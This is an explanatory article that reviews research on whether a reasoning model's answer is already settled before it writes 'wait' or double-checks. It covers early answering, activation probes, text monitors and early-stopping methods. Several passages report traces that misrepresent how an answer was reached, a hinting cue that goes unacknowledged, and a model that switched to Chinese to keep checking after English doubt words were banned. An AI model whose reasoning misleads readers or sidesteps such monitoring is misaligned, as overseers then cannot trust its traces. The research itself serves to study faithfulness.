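# Performative reconsideration: when a reasoning model's answer is fixed before it voices doubt

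## What it means for an answer to be fixed before the model voices doubt

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it gives an answer. The trace often contains remarks such as "wait" or "let me double-check" that signal doubt, a check or a change of approach, but the model often then gives the answer it already had. These remarks are performative reconsideration if the answer was already fixed when the model wrote them. The term doesn't imply deceit. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses "performative" more broadly, for cases where a model becomes strongly confident in an answer and keeps writing without showing that confidence in the text.

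Different experiments measure different things when they test whether an answer is "fixed", so an answer can be fixed by one measure but not by another.

### How a model writes a trace

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To choose the next token, the model passes the whole text so far through a stack of layers, each of which computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token position. The model uses the activations at the last position to assign a probability to each token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. This loop produces both the trace and the final answer, with a marker between them to close the trace.

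A model's activations at a given position depend only on the tokens up to that position, so whatever a researcher finds in the activations of the question cannot have come from the reasoning that follows. *MicroLens* (2026) applies this fact to a question whose answer is Canberra. The paper uses a tool that translates activations into words, and the tool ranked "Canberra" first at the question mark, before the model had written any reasoning.

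Every token the model writes becomes input to later steps. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), an essay on self-correction as a figure of speech, points out that the words "wait, let me reconsider" change the context and so make other lines of reasoning more probable, regardless of what happened inside the model when it wrote them. Extra tokens also give the model more computation, as *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) notes. An expression of doubt therefore always has some effect on the computation, but it may not affect the answer. Because the software draws tokens at random, the same half-finished trace can end in different answers on different runs, so any claim that an answer is fixed is a claim about probabilities.

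### The "aha moment" and an older worry

The best-known report of a model voicing doubt is in *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025). DeepSeek-AI trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning and answer between the right tags, but not for the quality of the reasoning. During training, accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, the traces grew longer, and at one stage the word "wait" suddenly became much more common. DeepSeek-AI called this an "aha moment" and printed an example. Partway through an equation with nested square roots, the model wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then went back to the original equation and squared both sides, as it had at the start. The example breaks off before an answer, so it doesn't show whether the doubt changed anything.

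*Steering the Teacher* (2026) sorts phrases that voice doubt into verification ("let me check"), backtracking ("hold on", "actually") and hedging ("perhaps", "hmm"). A list of such phrases is only a rough detector, however. In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) describes a run in which a small model checked its work in Chinese after the English doubt words were banned.

Even before reasoning models existed, people suspected that a model's written reasoning might not reflect what produced its answer. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues found that a biasing feature in the prompt could change a model's answer while the model's explanation never mentioned it, a result that *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) treats as established. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), people had trusted written reasoning largely because models that wrote out their steps got more questions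 right and the steps looked like reasoning. Performative reconsideration concerns when the answer was fixed, rather than whether the explanation leaves out a cause. It can occur without a hidden hint, even if every line of the trace is true.

### Three senses of "fixed"

Suppose a model is working out 17 × 24, and take some point part-way through the trace.

The answer is behaviourally fixed at that point if the model, when stopped and made to answer immediately, gives the same answer it would have given at the end. This test is called early answering. The answer is representationally fixed if a researcher can read it from the model's activations, usually with a probe, which is a small classifier trained to predict the final answer from them. The answer is causally fixed if later text would not change it. In that case, if the model continues from that point a hundred separate times, nearly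 every run reaches the same answer, whatever doubts come up along the way.

Even in this small calculation, an answer can be fixed in one sense but not another. The model might guess 398 and repeat it whenever anyone stops it in the first few lines, then do the multiplication and arrive at 408. Its stopped answer was stable, but later text changed it. Or the model might have just written that 17 × 20 is 340. If stopped there, it may well output 340, although nearly every continuation would add the remaining 68 and finish at 408. A probe might find 408 in the activations then, even though the model would not yet output it.

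The 340 case also shows that a predictable ending is not enough to make reconsideration performative, because the model still has to add the 68. The model must already assign the answer a high probability, and later text must be very unlikely to change it.

Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, found something close to the 340 case in real four- and six-digit additions. Versions of the Olmo-3 model could often give the right sum when stopped before any working. They did much worse when stopped after the first few steps, and recovered only near the end. By the halfway point, no more than 18.8% of the trajectories in any condition had reached a step after which the stopped answer stayed correct. Dalton suggests that a half-finished calculation pulls the output towards partial results, even when the activations still contain the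 information needed for the full answer.

### A worked example

The following trace is invented. The question asks when a train arrives if it leaves at 14:40 and takes 2 hours 35 minutes.

1. I need to add the journey time to the departure time.
2. 14:40 plus 2 hours is 16:40.
3. 16:40 plus 35 minutes is 17:15.
4. That is a quarter past five in the afternoon.
5. The question mentions no change of time zone.
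6. So the train should arrive at 17:15.
7. Let me double-check.
8. 14:40 plus 35 minutes is 15:15.
9. 15:15 plus 2 hours is 17:15.
10. The train arrives at 17:15.

Suppose the answer settles at step 3, the model voices doubt at step 7, and the final answer is unchanged. Was the answer fixed when the model wrote step 7?

To test whether the answer is fixed in the behavioural sense, an experimenter cuts the trace after step 6 and asks for the answer. The model should answer 17:15 with high probability. To show that the answer was already fixed at step 3, the experimenter must also cut after steps 3, 4 and 5 and get the same answer each time. This test is easy to pass here because the trace already states 17:15 and the model only has to copy it.

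If the answer is fixed in the representational sense, a probe reading the activations at the end of step 6 should return 17:15. But the probe has to be detecting 17:15 as the final answer, and it could score well by detecting whichever time the model is about to write. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested for this confusion on puzzles with several candidate answers. Just before one model named a wrong candidate, their probe identified that candidate 96.6% of the time and the eventual answer 22.1% of the time, which is near chance. The confusion does not always occur. With a different model, task and kind of probe, the eventual answer was easier to read than the candidate about to be named.

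To test whether the answer is fixed in the causal sense, the experimenter restarts the model from the end of step 6 many times. In some runs the model will answer at once, in some it will check by another route, and in a few it will make a mistake. The runs with mistakes are the most informative. Suppose that in one of them step 8 comes out as 15:05 and step 9 as 17:05, which clashes with the earlier answer of 17:15. The later text has altered the answer if the model switches to 17:05, but not if it reworks the sum and returns to 17:15 or simply ignores the clash.

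### When the measures disagree

Vitenko let Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model, think until four forced answers in a row agreed, which is a fair standard for a behaviourally fixed answer. On 387 questions, mostly school mathematics, returning the agreed answer gave 39.5% accuracy, while letting the model keep reasoning gave 53.2%. Some of that gap came from how the answer was obtained, since ending the reasoning there and letting the model write up its answer normally gave 49.4%. The remaining gap of about four points shows that on some questions, an answer that looked settled was still open to change.

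Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) found the opposite in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*. Inserting a false correction usually changed the answer the model gave if stopped, but barely affected its final answer. At 90 points where a trace had reached a correct answer, they inserted a sentence beginning "Wait, I made an error earlier", followed by a wrong answer. When stopped straight afterwards, the model gave the wrong answer 64.4% of the time. When allowed to continue, it finished with the correct answer 93.6% of the time, compared with 94.4% without the insertion.

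Zhou and colleagues use "commitment" for the probability that the answer given now would be correct, and "verdict" for the probability that the final answer will be correct. Commitment minus verdict is the accuracy gained by stopping now. If the verdict is 50%, stopping gains 25 percentage points when the commitment is 75% and loses 25 when it is 25%. Because a fixed answer can be wrong, neither quantity measures whether the answer is fixed.

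An answer can also change after a probe of the model's activations predicts it with high confidence, so high confidence alone doesn't show that the answer is fixed. Boppana and colleagues describe DeepSeek-R1 answering a question about Python. The probe had reached 90% confidence in an answer that fitted Python 2. At step 38 of the trace, the model turned to the differences in Python 3, and both the probe's prediction and the written answer changed.

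Whether an answer counts as fixed also depends on who writes the text that follows. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested ordinary chat models that write their reasoning on request. Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed at most a fifth of the answers in 18 of 20 pairings of model and task. Replacing it with misleading reasoning changed more than half of every model's answers on a task about spotting anachronisms. An answer may stay the same whatever the model is likely to write, yet change when someone else supplies the text. For performative reconsideration, the model's own likely text is what matters, because the model itself voices the doubt.

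### Lying, checking and working things out

To lie is, roughly, to assert something one believes false in order to deceive. In the invented trace, "Let me double-check" is followed by an actual second calculation, so it is hard to identify a false assertion. Boppana and colleagues compare traces with the philosopher Paul Grice's rules for cooperative conversation. They argue that training for correct answers tends to keep a trace relevant and "not blatantly false", but gives the model no reason to be brief or to say early on that it has settled on an answer. In their clearest performative case, which fits this argument, DeepSeek-R1 was asked what the term "New World Order" meant. It wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe stayed above 90% on one option from the start. The text misleads a reader about how open the question was,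 whether or not the model intends to mislead.

Telling performative reconsideration from a useful check is harder. Some checks are clearly useful. In one trace that Vitenko reproduces, the model computes an area of 624, finds that the problem gives it as 288, and concludes that its coordinates must be wrong. A confirmatory check ends by keeping the earlier answer. It was not performative if a substantial share of the possible continuations would have reached a different answer, because the check could then have failed. If almost none would have, the answer was already fixed.

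A sound check of a correct sum is an intermediate case. It will almost never change the answer, because the sum is already correct. By the test of probabilities, the answer was fixed and the doubt was performative, but the same check might have caught an error if there had been one. Restarting the trace cannot show whether it would have. Testing that requires planting an error at step 3 and seeing whether the model catches it in steps 7 to 9.

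Performative reconsideration also differs from the reasoning that produces the answer, which is steps 2 and 3 in the train example. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) looked for the sentence at which a model's confidence in its final answer jumps, then altered numbers before or after it. On AIME 2025 problems, gpt-oss-20b kept its answer in 61% of runs when a fifth of the numbers before that sentence were changed, and in 95% when a fifth of the numbers after it were changed. In the second condition, however, the model could still use the original derivation, which was intact. Words of hesitation were frequent in the text after that sentence. Scalena and colleagues caution that this text may have uses that a forced answer does not reveal, such as supporting a follow-up question.

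*Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (Li, Damianou and colleagues, 2025) builds on work by Emmons and colleagues from the same year to draw a general distinction between two roles a trace can play. It can serve as computation, where the model relies on the written steps to reach its answer, or as rationalisation, a plausible account written after the answer is settled. A single trace can contain both. In the train example, steps 2 and 3 could be computation and steps 7 to 9 rationalisation.

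How much a model relies on its written steps seems to depend on how hard it finds the task. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) planted an error in one step and made the model continue from there. Gemma-2-9B, a chat model, followed the error to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school arithmetic and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning problems. The two sets received different kinds of error, but the gap remained when Jia and Mu matched the error types. When the model recovered, it may have ignored the written step or read and corrected it. Jia and Mu used a second model to sort these recoveries, and the share it labelled as ignoring the error ranged from 4.0% to 89.2% depending on how they worded its instructions.

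## Cutting the reasoning short and asking for the answer

Early answering is the most direct way to find out when an answer became behaviourally fixed. The experimenter keeps only the first part of a finished trace and adds a prompt that makes the model answer at once. For a reasoning model, the prompt is usually the marker that closes the trace, followed by a phrase such as "the final answer is". *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) repeats this after every step, which produces a sequence of answers starting with the one the model gives with no reasoning. The experimenter then checks which answers match the final one.

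### The area over the curve

Over many questions, the share of matching answers can be plotted against the share of the trace seen. If the curve starts high, the model mostly gave its final answer without any of the reasoning. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, reduced the curve to one number, the area over the curve.

Take an invented case. The answers match the final one 40% of the time with none of the trace, 70% after a quarter, 90% after half, 96% after three quarters and 100% at the end. With straight lines between the points, the area under each quarter of the curve is its width times the average height of its two ends:

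0.25 × (0.55 + 0.80 + 0.93 + 0.98) = 0.815

The area over the curve is 1 − 0.815 = 0.185. It would be 0 if the answer never changed and close to 1 if the answer appeared only at the end. Lanham and colleagues calculated the area for each trace length and weighted it by the share of traces with that length. If three quarters of the traces have four sentences and an area of 0.185, and the rest have six sentences and an area of 0.305, the weighted average for the task is 0.215.

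An average like this doesn't show when the answer was fixed in any single trace. A 70% match at the first quarter could mean that 70% of the traces had settled, or that every trace had a 70% probability of giving its final answer at that point. *CASE* (2026) computes the area for each trace separately, which helps. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) makes a bigger change by plotting accuracy instead of agreement. A model that picked a wrong answer at the start and kept it would score 0 by agreement but 1 by accuracy, so only the agreement score helps show whether an answer was fixed.

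### Results in chat models

Lanham and colleagues tested a 175-billion-parameter chat model on eight multiple-choice tasks and sampled 100 pieces of reasoning for each question. The reasoning averaged four sentences, which is short by today's standards.

| Task | Area over the curve | Accuracy without reasoning (%) | Accuracy with reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 0.44 | 28 | 43 |
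| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 42 | 43 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 68 | 71 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 71 | 66 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 59 | 63 |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 0.07 | 82 | 84 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 0.05 | 88 | 90 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 96 | 96 |

On the algebra problems, the reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time, and answers given before the last two sentences of reasoning seldom matched the final one. On the three science sets, it changed the answer less than 10% of the time. The area had little to do with whether reasoning helped, so reasoning can evidently change an answer without improving it. LogiQA had the second-largest area although its accuracy barely changed, and on HellaSwag the reasoning lowered accuracy.

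As a check, Lanham and colleagues also replaced one sentence of the reasoning with a mistaken version and let the model continue from there. The tasks ranked in almost the same order as when the reasoning was cut short.

To compare models of different sizes, Lanham and colleagues used only the first point of the curve, which shows how often the answer with no reasoning matched the answer with all of it. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than one with 175 billion. On addition problems with 2 to 16 numbers, larger models changed their answers less, and every model changed its answers less on easier problems. Lanham and colleagues concluded that larger models often produce less faithful reasoning. They also noted that reasoning written after the conclusion can still be faithful, and that they had no independent way to see how the model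 reached its answers.

### Early answers in reasoning models

Reasoning models write far longer traces, so there is more text that could steer the answer. In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested whether it does, using multiple-choice questions mostly from common-sense and analytical tests where written reasoning had brought little benefit. They compared ordinary instruction-tuned models, reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning, and distilled models, which were trained to imitate text written by DeepSeek-R1. The distilled models changed their first answer in 65% of cases, the instruction-tuned models in 25% and the models trained by reinforcement learning in 24%, though the models trained by reinforcement learning corrected their mistakes more often than the instruction-tuned models.

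Comparing only the first and last answers misses cases where a model wavers and then returns to its first answer. Lewis-Lim and colleagues therefore also recorded, after each step, the probability that the model gave to its eventual answer. For Qwen3-32B, this probability often stayed flat, except on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. For QwQ-32B, it fluctuated even when the first and last answers were the same. In the distilled models, it often jumped near the end, frequently at the last step. Lewis-Lim and colleagues interpreted the jump to mean that the model needed the whole trace. It could also mean that the last step stated an answer that the forcing prompt had failed to elicit earlier.

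They then planted cues in the question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option. If a cue decides the answer, the probability of the cued option should be high before any reasoning. This was true of the models trained by reinforcement learning, and the probability stayed high and flat even when the trace credited the cue. In some distilled models, the probability rose during the reasoning although the trace never acknowledged the cue, so the reasoning helped produce the answer even though it left out a cause. A flat curve is therefore decent evidence that the answer was fixed early, but it doesn't show that the trace misreports the reason.

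In *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning*, Liu and Wang (2025) cut each trace after every sentence and found the earliest point from which the early answer never changed. If that point is the seventh sentence of ten, the answer convergence ratio is 0.7. For a distilled model with 32 billion parameters, the ratios were most often near 0 on NaturalQuestions, a set of factual questions, around 0.8 on two sets of mathematics problems, and near 0.9 on GPQA and AIME 2024. Larger models generally converged sooner.

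One of Liu and Wang's traces looks a lot like performative reconsideration. Carlos spends $90 on planting a lemon tree that brings in $7.50 a year after costs, and the question asks how many years it will be until he starts earning money. The model divides, gets 12, writes "Wait, let me double-check my calculations" and confirms 12. Liu and Wang count everything after the model first gets 12 as redundant. But after 12 years Carlos has only broken even, so on a strict reading he starts earning in the thirteenth year, and the model missed this when it checked.

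### Stopping early to save tokens

If the end of a trace rarely changes the answer, stopping the model early can save money. Several groups have built systems that do this, which also test on a large scale whether the omitted text affected the answer.

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Scaling LLM Reasoning with Certaindex*, describe a method called Dynasor. About every 64 tokens, it inserts the sentence "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem", records the answer that follows, deletes the insertion and lets the model continue. Dynasor ends the trace once enough of the most recent answers agree, ignoring any that contain words like "wait" or "hmm". On a school mathematics competition, DeepSeek-R1 could typically give the correct answer after 830 tokens but wrote 2,700. After looking at one such trace, Fu and colleagues attributed most of the excess to "self-doubt",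 in which the model kept re-checking an answer it already had right. With distilled models, Dynasor used 11% to 29% fewer tokens at the same accuracy.

A second system, DEER, tests the answer when the model voices doubt. As described in *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models* (Yang, Si and colleagues, 2025), DEER replaces the word "Wait" with a prompt for a trial answer, then averages the probabilities the model gives to that answer's tokens. If the average exceeds a threshold, DEER ends the trace. Otherwise the model resumes reasoning from where it was interrupted. With a 14-billion-parameter distilled model on four benchmarks, this made the traces 43% shorter while accuracy rose from 67.6% to 69.3%. In the version published in 2026, Yang and colleagues report average cuts in trace length of 19.1% to 80.1% across 11 models and 10 benchmarks, with accuracy up by 0.3% to 5.0%.

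So when a model can already give a confident answer at the point where it writes "Wait", further reasoning does not improve accuracy on average. It may still change individual answers, since gains and losses can cancel out. In an earlier experiment that cut the reasoning off at fixed points, Yang and colleagues found AIME questions that the model got right only if they stopped it early.

Cutting further back does lower accuracy. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) cut traces at points where the model was especially uncertain about the next token. Removing 67.4% of the reasoning tokens lowered accuracy by 8.6%.

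Confidence in a trial answer can also be too high. According to *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026), this is true of the Qwen3 models, so DEER adds a condition for them. After the trial answer, the model must itself produce the marker that closes the trace. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, this condition alone gave better accuracy than confidence alone.

### What a forced answer measures

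Early answering responds to at least one case where the answer is available early. *Self-Commitment Latency* (2026) compared ordinary prompts with prompts that contained a hint to the answer. With the hint, the forced answers matched the final answer after less reasoning, as they should if the model took its answer from the prompt. Whether the curve ever moved backwards barely distinguished the two kinds of prompt, scoring 0.520 on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

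The problem with this method is that the prompt produces an answer whether or not the model has settled on one. In *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026) describe a model that answered 37 to a mathematics problem ten times in a row as they cut its trace at successive points. When allowed to finish, it reached the correct answer, 46. To test the prompt's influence, they also tried two wordings of the request at the same cuts. The two answers differed 54% of the time in the first tenth of a trace and 16% of the time near the end, and neither wording was noticeably more accurate overall. If the model had settled on an answer early, both wordings should have produced it.

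They also sorted by hand 134 cases where the forced answers agreed on a wrong answer. The model had not settled on the answer in 57% of these cases, the format of the request had produced it in 19%, and the model had settled on a wrong value in only 25%. All the cases came from one small model on one benchmark, with a rule that stopped the reasoning after only a few forced answers agreed. Unsettled answers are most likely under such a rule.

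*The Detection-Extraction Gap* (2026) attributes these failures to the form of the request. Normal reasoning doesn't contain a half-finished derivation followed by a demand for the answer, so the model tends to output whatever it has so far, like the 340 in the earlier multiplication example. In 59% of the failures, the output was only one or two characters long. When the model continued normally from the same point, it often succeeded where the forced answer had failed. In these cases early answering dates the answer too late, because the model was already on course for it. For reasoning models, the gap between forced answers and normal continuation fell below five percentage points by the time they had seen 70% of the trace.

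This method can also err by dating the answer too early, because the marker that closes a trace does not always stop the reasoning. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, looked at what four models wrote after DEER or Dynasor had inserted the marker. Some kept reasoning in the space meant for the answer, with more "Wait"s, and then closed the trace a second time. QwQ-32B did this in 34% of cases with DEER and 23% with Dynasor, while two other models did it in fewer than 3%. One distilled model never did it when it had ended the trace itself. With DEER on mathematics problems, it happened in about 40% of cases where the cut removed at least nine tenths of the reasoning.

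The extra reasoning seems to have improved accuracy. When Koh and colleagues suppressed much of it by making the model pay more attention to the inserted marker, accuracy fell from 91.9% to 79.8% on the 99 MATH-500 problems where that distilled model had carried on reasoning. An experimenter who let the model write freely after the cut would have credited the shortened trace with correct answers that probably depended on the extra reasoning.

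No method avoids this problem completely. Mo and colleagues limit the answer to 32 tokens, and *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) limits it to 64, which prevents further reasoning. But the tighter the limit, the more the model has to answer from whatever it has so far. In Vitenko's experiment, forcing the answer lowered accuracy by about ten points compared with letting the model write it up normally from the same stopping point. It seems best to try two wordings of the request for an answer, compare the results with letting the model continue freely from the same point, and distrust any estimate of when the answer was fixed that depends on which of these is used.

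The model also does some computation when it processes the prompt asking for an answer and when it produces even a one-token answer, but this probably matters less. Lanham and colleagues replaced the reasoning with dots, up to the length of the longest trace for the question, and found no gain in accuracy. They tested a 2023 chat model, however, and a current reasoning model may make better use of the extra tokens.

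### Agreement by chance

With four options, two random guesses match 25% of the time. But if a model picks A 70% of the time and each of the other letters 10% of the time, whatever the question, two unrelated answers match 0.49 + 0.03 = 52% of the time. The curve then starts at 52% even though the model hasn't yet settled on an answer.

*Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) found this in practice. Models that did no better than random guessing still scored high for unfaithful reasoning on Lanham and colleagues' measure, because they tended to give particular answers. The paper corrects for this by normalising the score for the model's sensitivity to the order of the options.

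The corrected score then rose almost linearly with accuracy. A model that can answer correctly without reasoning will give the same answer with or without it, so a good model looks unfaithful simply because it is good. The larger models that Lanham and colleagues tested may have scored badly for this reason. The test can still show when an answer was fixed, because an answer the model can give without reasoning is fixed early. But this problem weakens the inference that the reasoning is a pretence because the answer was fixed early.

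Early answering is poor at identifying individual unfaithful traces. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) measured how well the method's verdicts agreed with labels for single traces, using kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.02 or lower in six of eight pairings of model and dataset, and the highest value was 0.39. The labels cover faithfulness in general, so a low score does not necessarily mean that the method misjudged when the answer was fixed.

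A model may also settle on an answer early and write it early in the trace. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) measured how often models strongly favoured an answer by the midpoint of the trace, and how closely the timing of that preference matched the answer's appearance in the text. The two measures were almost uncorrelated (0.05) across 56 configurations of model and benchmark.

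### The hindsight problem

If the early answer changes during a trace, it is by definition stable after the last change. An experimenter can identify that change as the last only once the trace is finished, so the stability afterward doesn't show that the answer was already fixed at that point.

A hypothetical model has a 10% chance of changing its answer at each of ten steps, so it never settles. The chance that it makes no change in the last five steps is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59%. An experimenter who dates the answer by its last change will report that 59% of traces had settled by the halfway point, even though each of those traces still had a 41% chance of a later change at that point. In 35% of traces the answer never changes, and the experimenter will conclude that it was fixed from the start.

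The convergence ratio of Liu and Wang has this weakness. They also tried a rule that could work without hindsight, which ended the trace as soon as ten cuts in a row gave the same answer. Here are the results for the 32-billion-parameter distilled model:

| Task | Typical convergence ratio | Accuracy with full trace (%) | Accuracy with the stopping rule (%) | Tokens saved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
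| NaturalQuestions | near 0 | 35.0 | 38.4 | 36.7 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 0.8 | 89.4 | 87.6 | 18.3 |
| MATH-500 | 0.8 | 91.0 | 55.0 | 74.7 |
| GPQA | 0.9 | 33.3 | 14.1 | 76.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 0.9 | 73.3 | 13.3 | 82.0 |

Stopping at the convergence point can't reduce accuracy, because the answer there is the final answer. On MATH-500, that would typically save about a fifth of the sentences. The rule of stopping once the answer has been stable for ten sentences saved three quarters of the tokens but reduced accuracy by 36 points, so it must often have stopped at an answer that later changed. The loss on GSM8K was small, probably because ten sentences make up much of its short traces. Liu and Wang also trained a small network to decide from the model's activations when to stop, and on MATH-500 it kept accuracy at 90% while saving 17% of the tokens.

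Other ways of estimating when an answer was fixed depend even more on hindsight. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* uses the earliest cut at which the forced answer is correct, even if later cuts give a wrong answer, so a lucky guess counts. The 830-token figure that Fu and colleagues report also depends on knowing the correct answer.

The remedy is to take every trace in which the last few forced answers agree and count how many later change. Mo and colleagues did this on 3,420 traces from two models. With a single forced answer and no required agreement, 60% of the stops gave an answer that the model later dropped. Requiring 12 agreeing answers reduced this to 10.6%, and requiring 24 reduced it to 7.0%. Requiring 30 did not reduce it further and saved only 8% of the tokens. Most of the changes that these stops prevented would have been useful. Of the 216 such changes under the 12-answer rule,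 155 would have corrected a wrong answer, 45 would have replaced one wrong answer with another, and 16 would have replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

To avoid picking a good rule after the fact, Mo and colleagues also set their standards in advance, then tried 3,520 rules based on agreement. The strictest standard required saving at least 10% of the tokens while losing no more than one point of accuracy. None of the rules met this standard or either of the two looser ones. The released version of Dynasor, at its default setting, lost 56 to 70 points. This doesn't contradict the savings that Fu and colleagues report for particular models, benchmarks and settings, but it does show that those savings are a poor guide to a new case. DEER met all three standards, and at the strictest it saved 28.2% of the tokens while losing 0.33 points.

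That seems to conflict with *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026), which used complete traces to find the first place where each kind of rule would have stopped. The answer at that point was wrong 64% of the time when the rule required three answers in a row to agree, and 44% of the time when it required high confidence. Two differences probably explain much of the gap. These figures include questions that the model would have got wrong anyway, of which there are many on AIME. The paper also checked confidence after every step, whereas DEER checks only where the model pauses to reconsider. When Mo and colleagues checked confidence at regular intervals instead, the most they could save for a loss of one point fell from 28.3% to 13.9%.

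So a confident answer at a "Wait" is much better evidence that the answer is fixed than a run of identical answers is, at least in competition mathematics, the only area Mo and colleagues tested. This evidence is still a rate across many traces. If 7% of stable answers later change, that could mean a 7% risk in every trace, or a large risk in a few traces and none in the rest. An experimenter has to restart the same trace from the same cut many times to tell which.

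## Reading the answer from the model's activations

Early answering interrupts the model with a request that may produce the answer. A probe avoids this, because the model writes its trace as usual and the researcher examines the saved activations afterwards. If the probe can predict the final answer well before the text reveals it, the activations already contained information about the answer, though the model may not yet have settled on it.

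### How a probe works

The researcher first collects many finished traces and labels every position in a trace with the answer the model eventually gave, whether right or wrong. A linear probe takes the activations from one layer at one token, a list of numbers h. For each answer option, it multiplies these numbers by a set of weights, adds up the products and adds a constant. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, write the result as

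softmax(Ah + b)

where A holds the weights and b the constants. The softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. With four options, scores of 2, 0, 0 and 0 become 71% for the first option and about 10% for each of the others. Training adjusts A and b until the probabilities fit the labels, and leaves the language model itself unchanged. The researcher then tests the probe on new questions.

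A linear probe can find the answer only if it is readable at the token where the probe looks. An attention probe looks at all the tokens so far. In its simplest form, it learns one more list of weights, q, and uses it to score each token's activations. A softmax turns these scores into shares that add up to 1, the probe averages the activations using the shares, and the linear formula does the rest:

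share of token t = softmax(q · hₜ)
average = sum of (share × hₜ) over all tokens so far
prediction = softmax(A × average + b)

Suppose the activations point clearly to option B at the token where the model finishes reading that option, and nowhere else. A linear probe applied 300 tokens later would miss this, but an attention probe can give that token most of the weight.

Applying the probe after every token gives a probability for each option at every point in the trace. Each reading uses only the text so far, which avoids part of the hindsight problem. A researcher can say that option B had a probability of 95% at step 4 without knowing how the trace ended.

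### Easy and hard questions

The main study of this kind is by Boppana and colleagues, who worked with DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS (120 billion). They trained attention probes on the models' answers to MMLU-Redux, a re-checked set of four-option exam questions, and cut the traces at random lengths so that the probes would work at any point in a trace. They tested the probes on 528 held-out questions, then applied the same probes to 157 questions from GPQA-Diamond, a harder subset of GPQA. They trained one probe for each layer and reported the best.

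On MMLU-Redux, the best attention probe for DeepSeek-R1 identified the final answer 88.0% of the time, averaged over all positions in a trace. The best linear probe did so 31.9% of the time, when chance was about 28%. Boppana and colleagues infer that the answer is not readable at every token. On GPQA-Diamond, the attention probes scored 67.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and 50.7% for GPT-OSS, and further training on a few GPQA questions made almost no difference.

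Boppana and colleagues compared the probe with forced answers and with a monitor, another language model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) that read only the text so far. The monitor named the option the model seemed to favor, or answered "N/A" if there was no sign of one in the text. The researchers instructed it not to solve the question itself and not to count a neutral review of the options as evidence. So where the probe outperforms the monitor, the answer is not yet evident from the text, but the text doesn't necessarily contradict that answer.

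On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start, and the monitor caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started much lower and improved gradually. To put a number on this, Boppana and colleagues compared how fast the accuracy of each method rose over the trace. If the probe went from 80% to 98% while the monitor went from 10% to 98%, the rises would be 0.18 and 0.88, and the difference would be 0.70. They did this with slopes, after fitting a smooth curve to each method's accuracy, and got these averages:

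| Model and questions | Probe compared with monitor | Forced answer compared with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

A probe that stayed 30 points ahead of the monitor throughout would also score 0, so a low figure means little unless the gap was small at the start. The gap did start small for DeepSeek-R1 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, the figure fell by only half on harder questions, so much of its text on those questions still lagged behind what the probe could read.

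The same questions are harder for smaller models, and the answer became readable later in their traces. On MMLU-Redux, the best probe's average accuracy was 55.4% for a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters, 64.5% with 7 billion, 71.8% with 14 billion and 73.4% with 32 billion. For the smallest model, accuracy started near chance and rose sharply only in the second half of the trace. The comparison is rough because many of the probes for the two largest distilled models failed, possibly from unstable training.

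Unlike Boppana and colleagues, Scalena and colleagues found that the point where confidence in the final answer jumps depended mainly on the model family, not on question difficulty. Across benchmarks of very different difficulty, the jump came after 13% to 23% of the trace in gemma-4-26B-A4B-it and after 43% to 68% in gpt-oss-20b. But they excluded every trace where the model could already answer correctly without reasoning. This removed the easiest questions, where Boppana and colleagues found most of the performative text, and so probably made the effect of difficulty look weaker.

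### Voiced doubt and the probe's confidence

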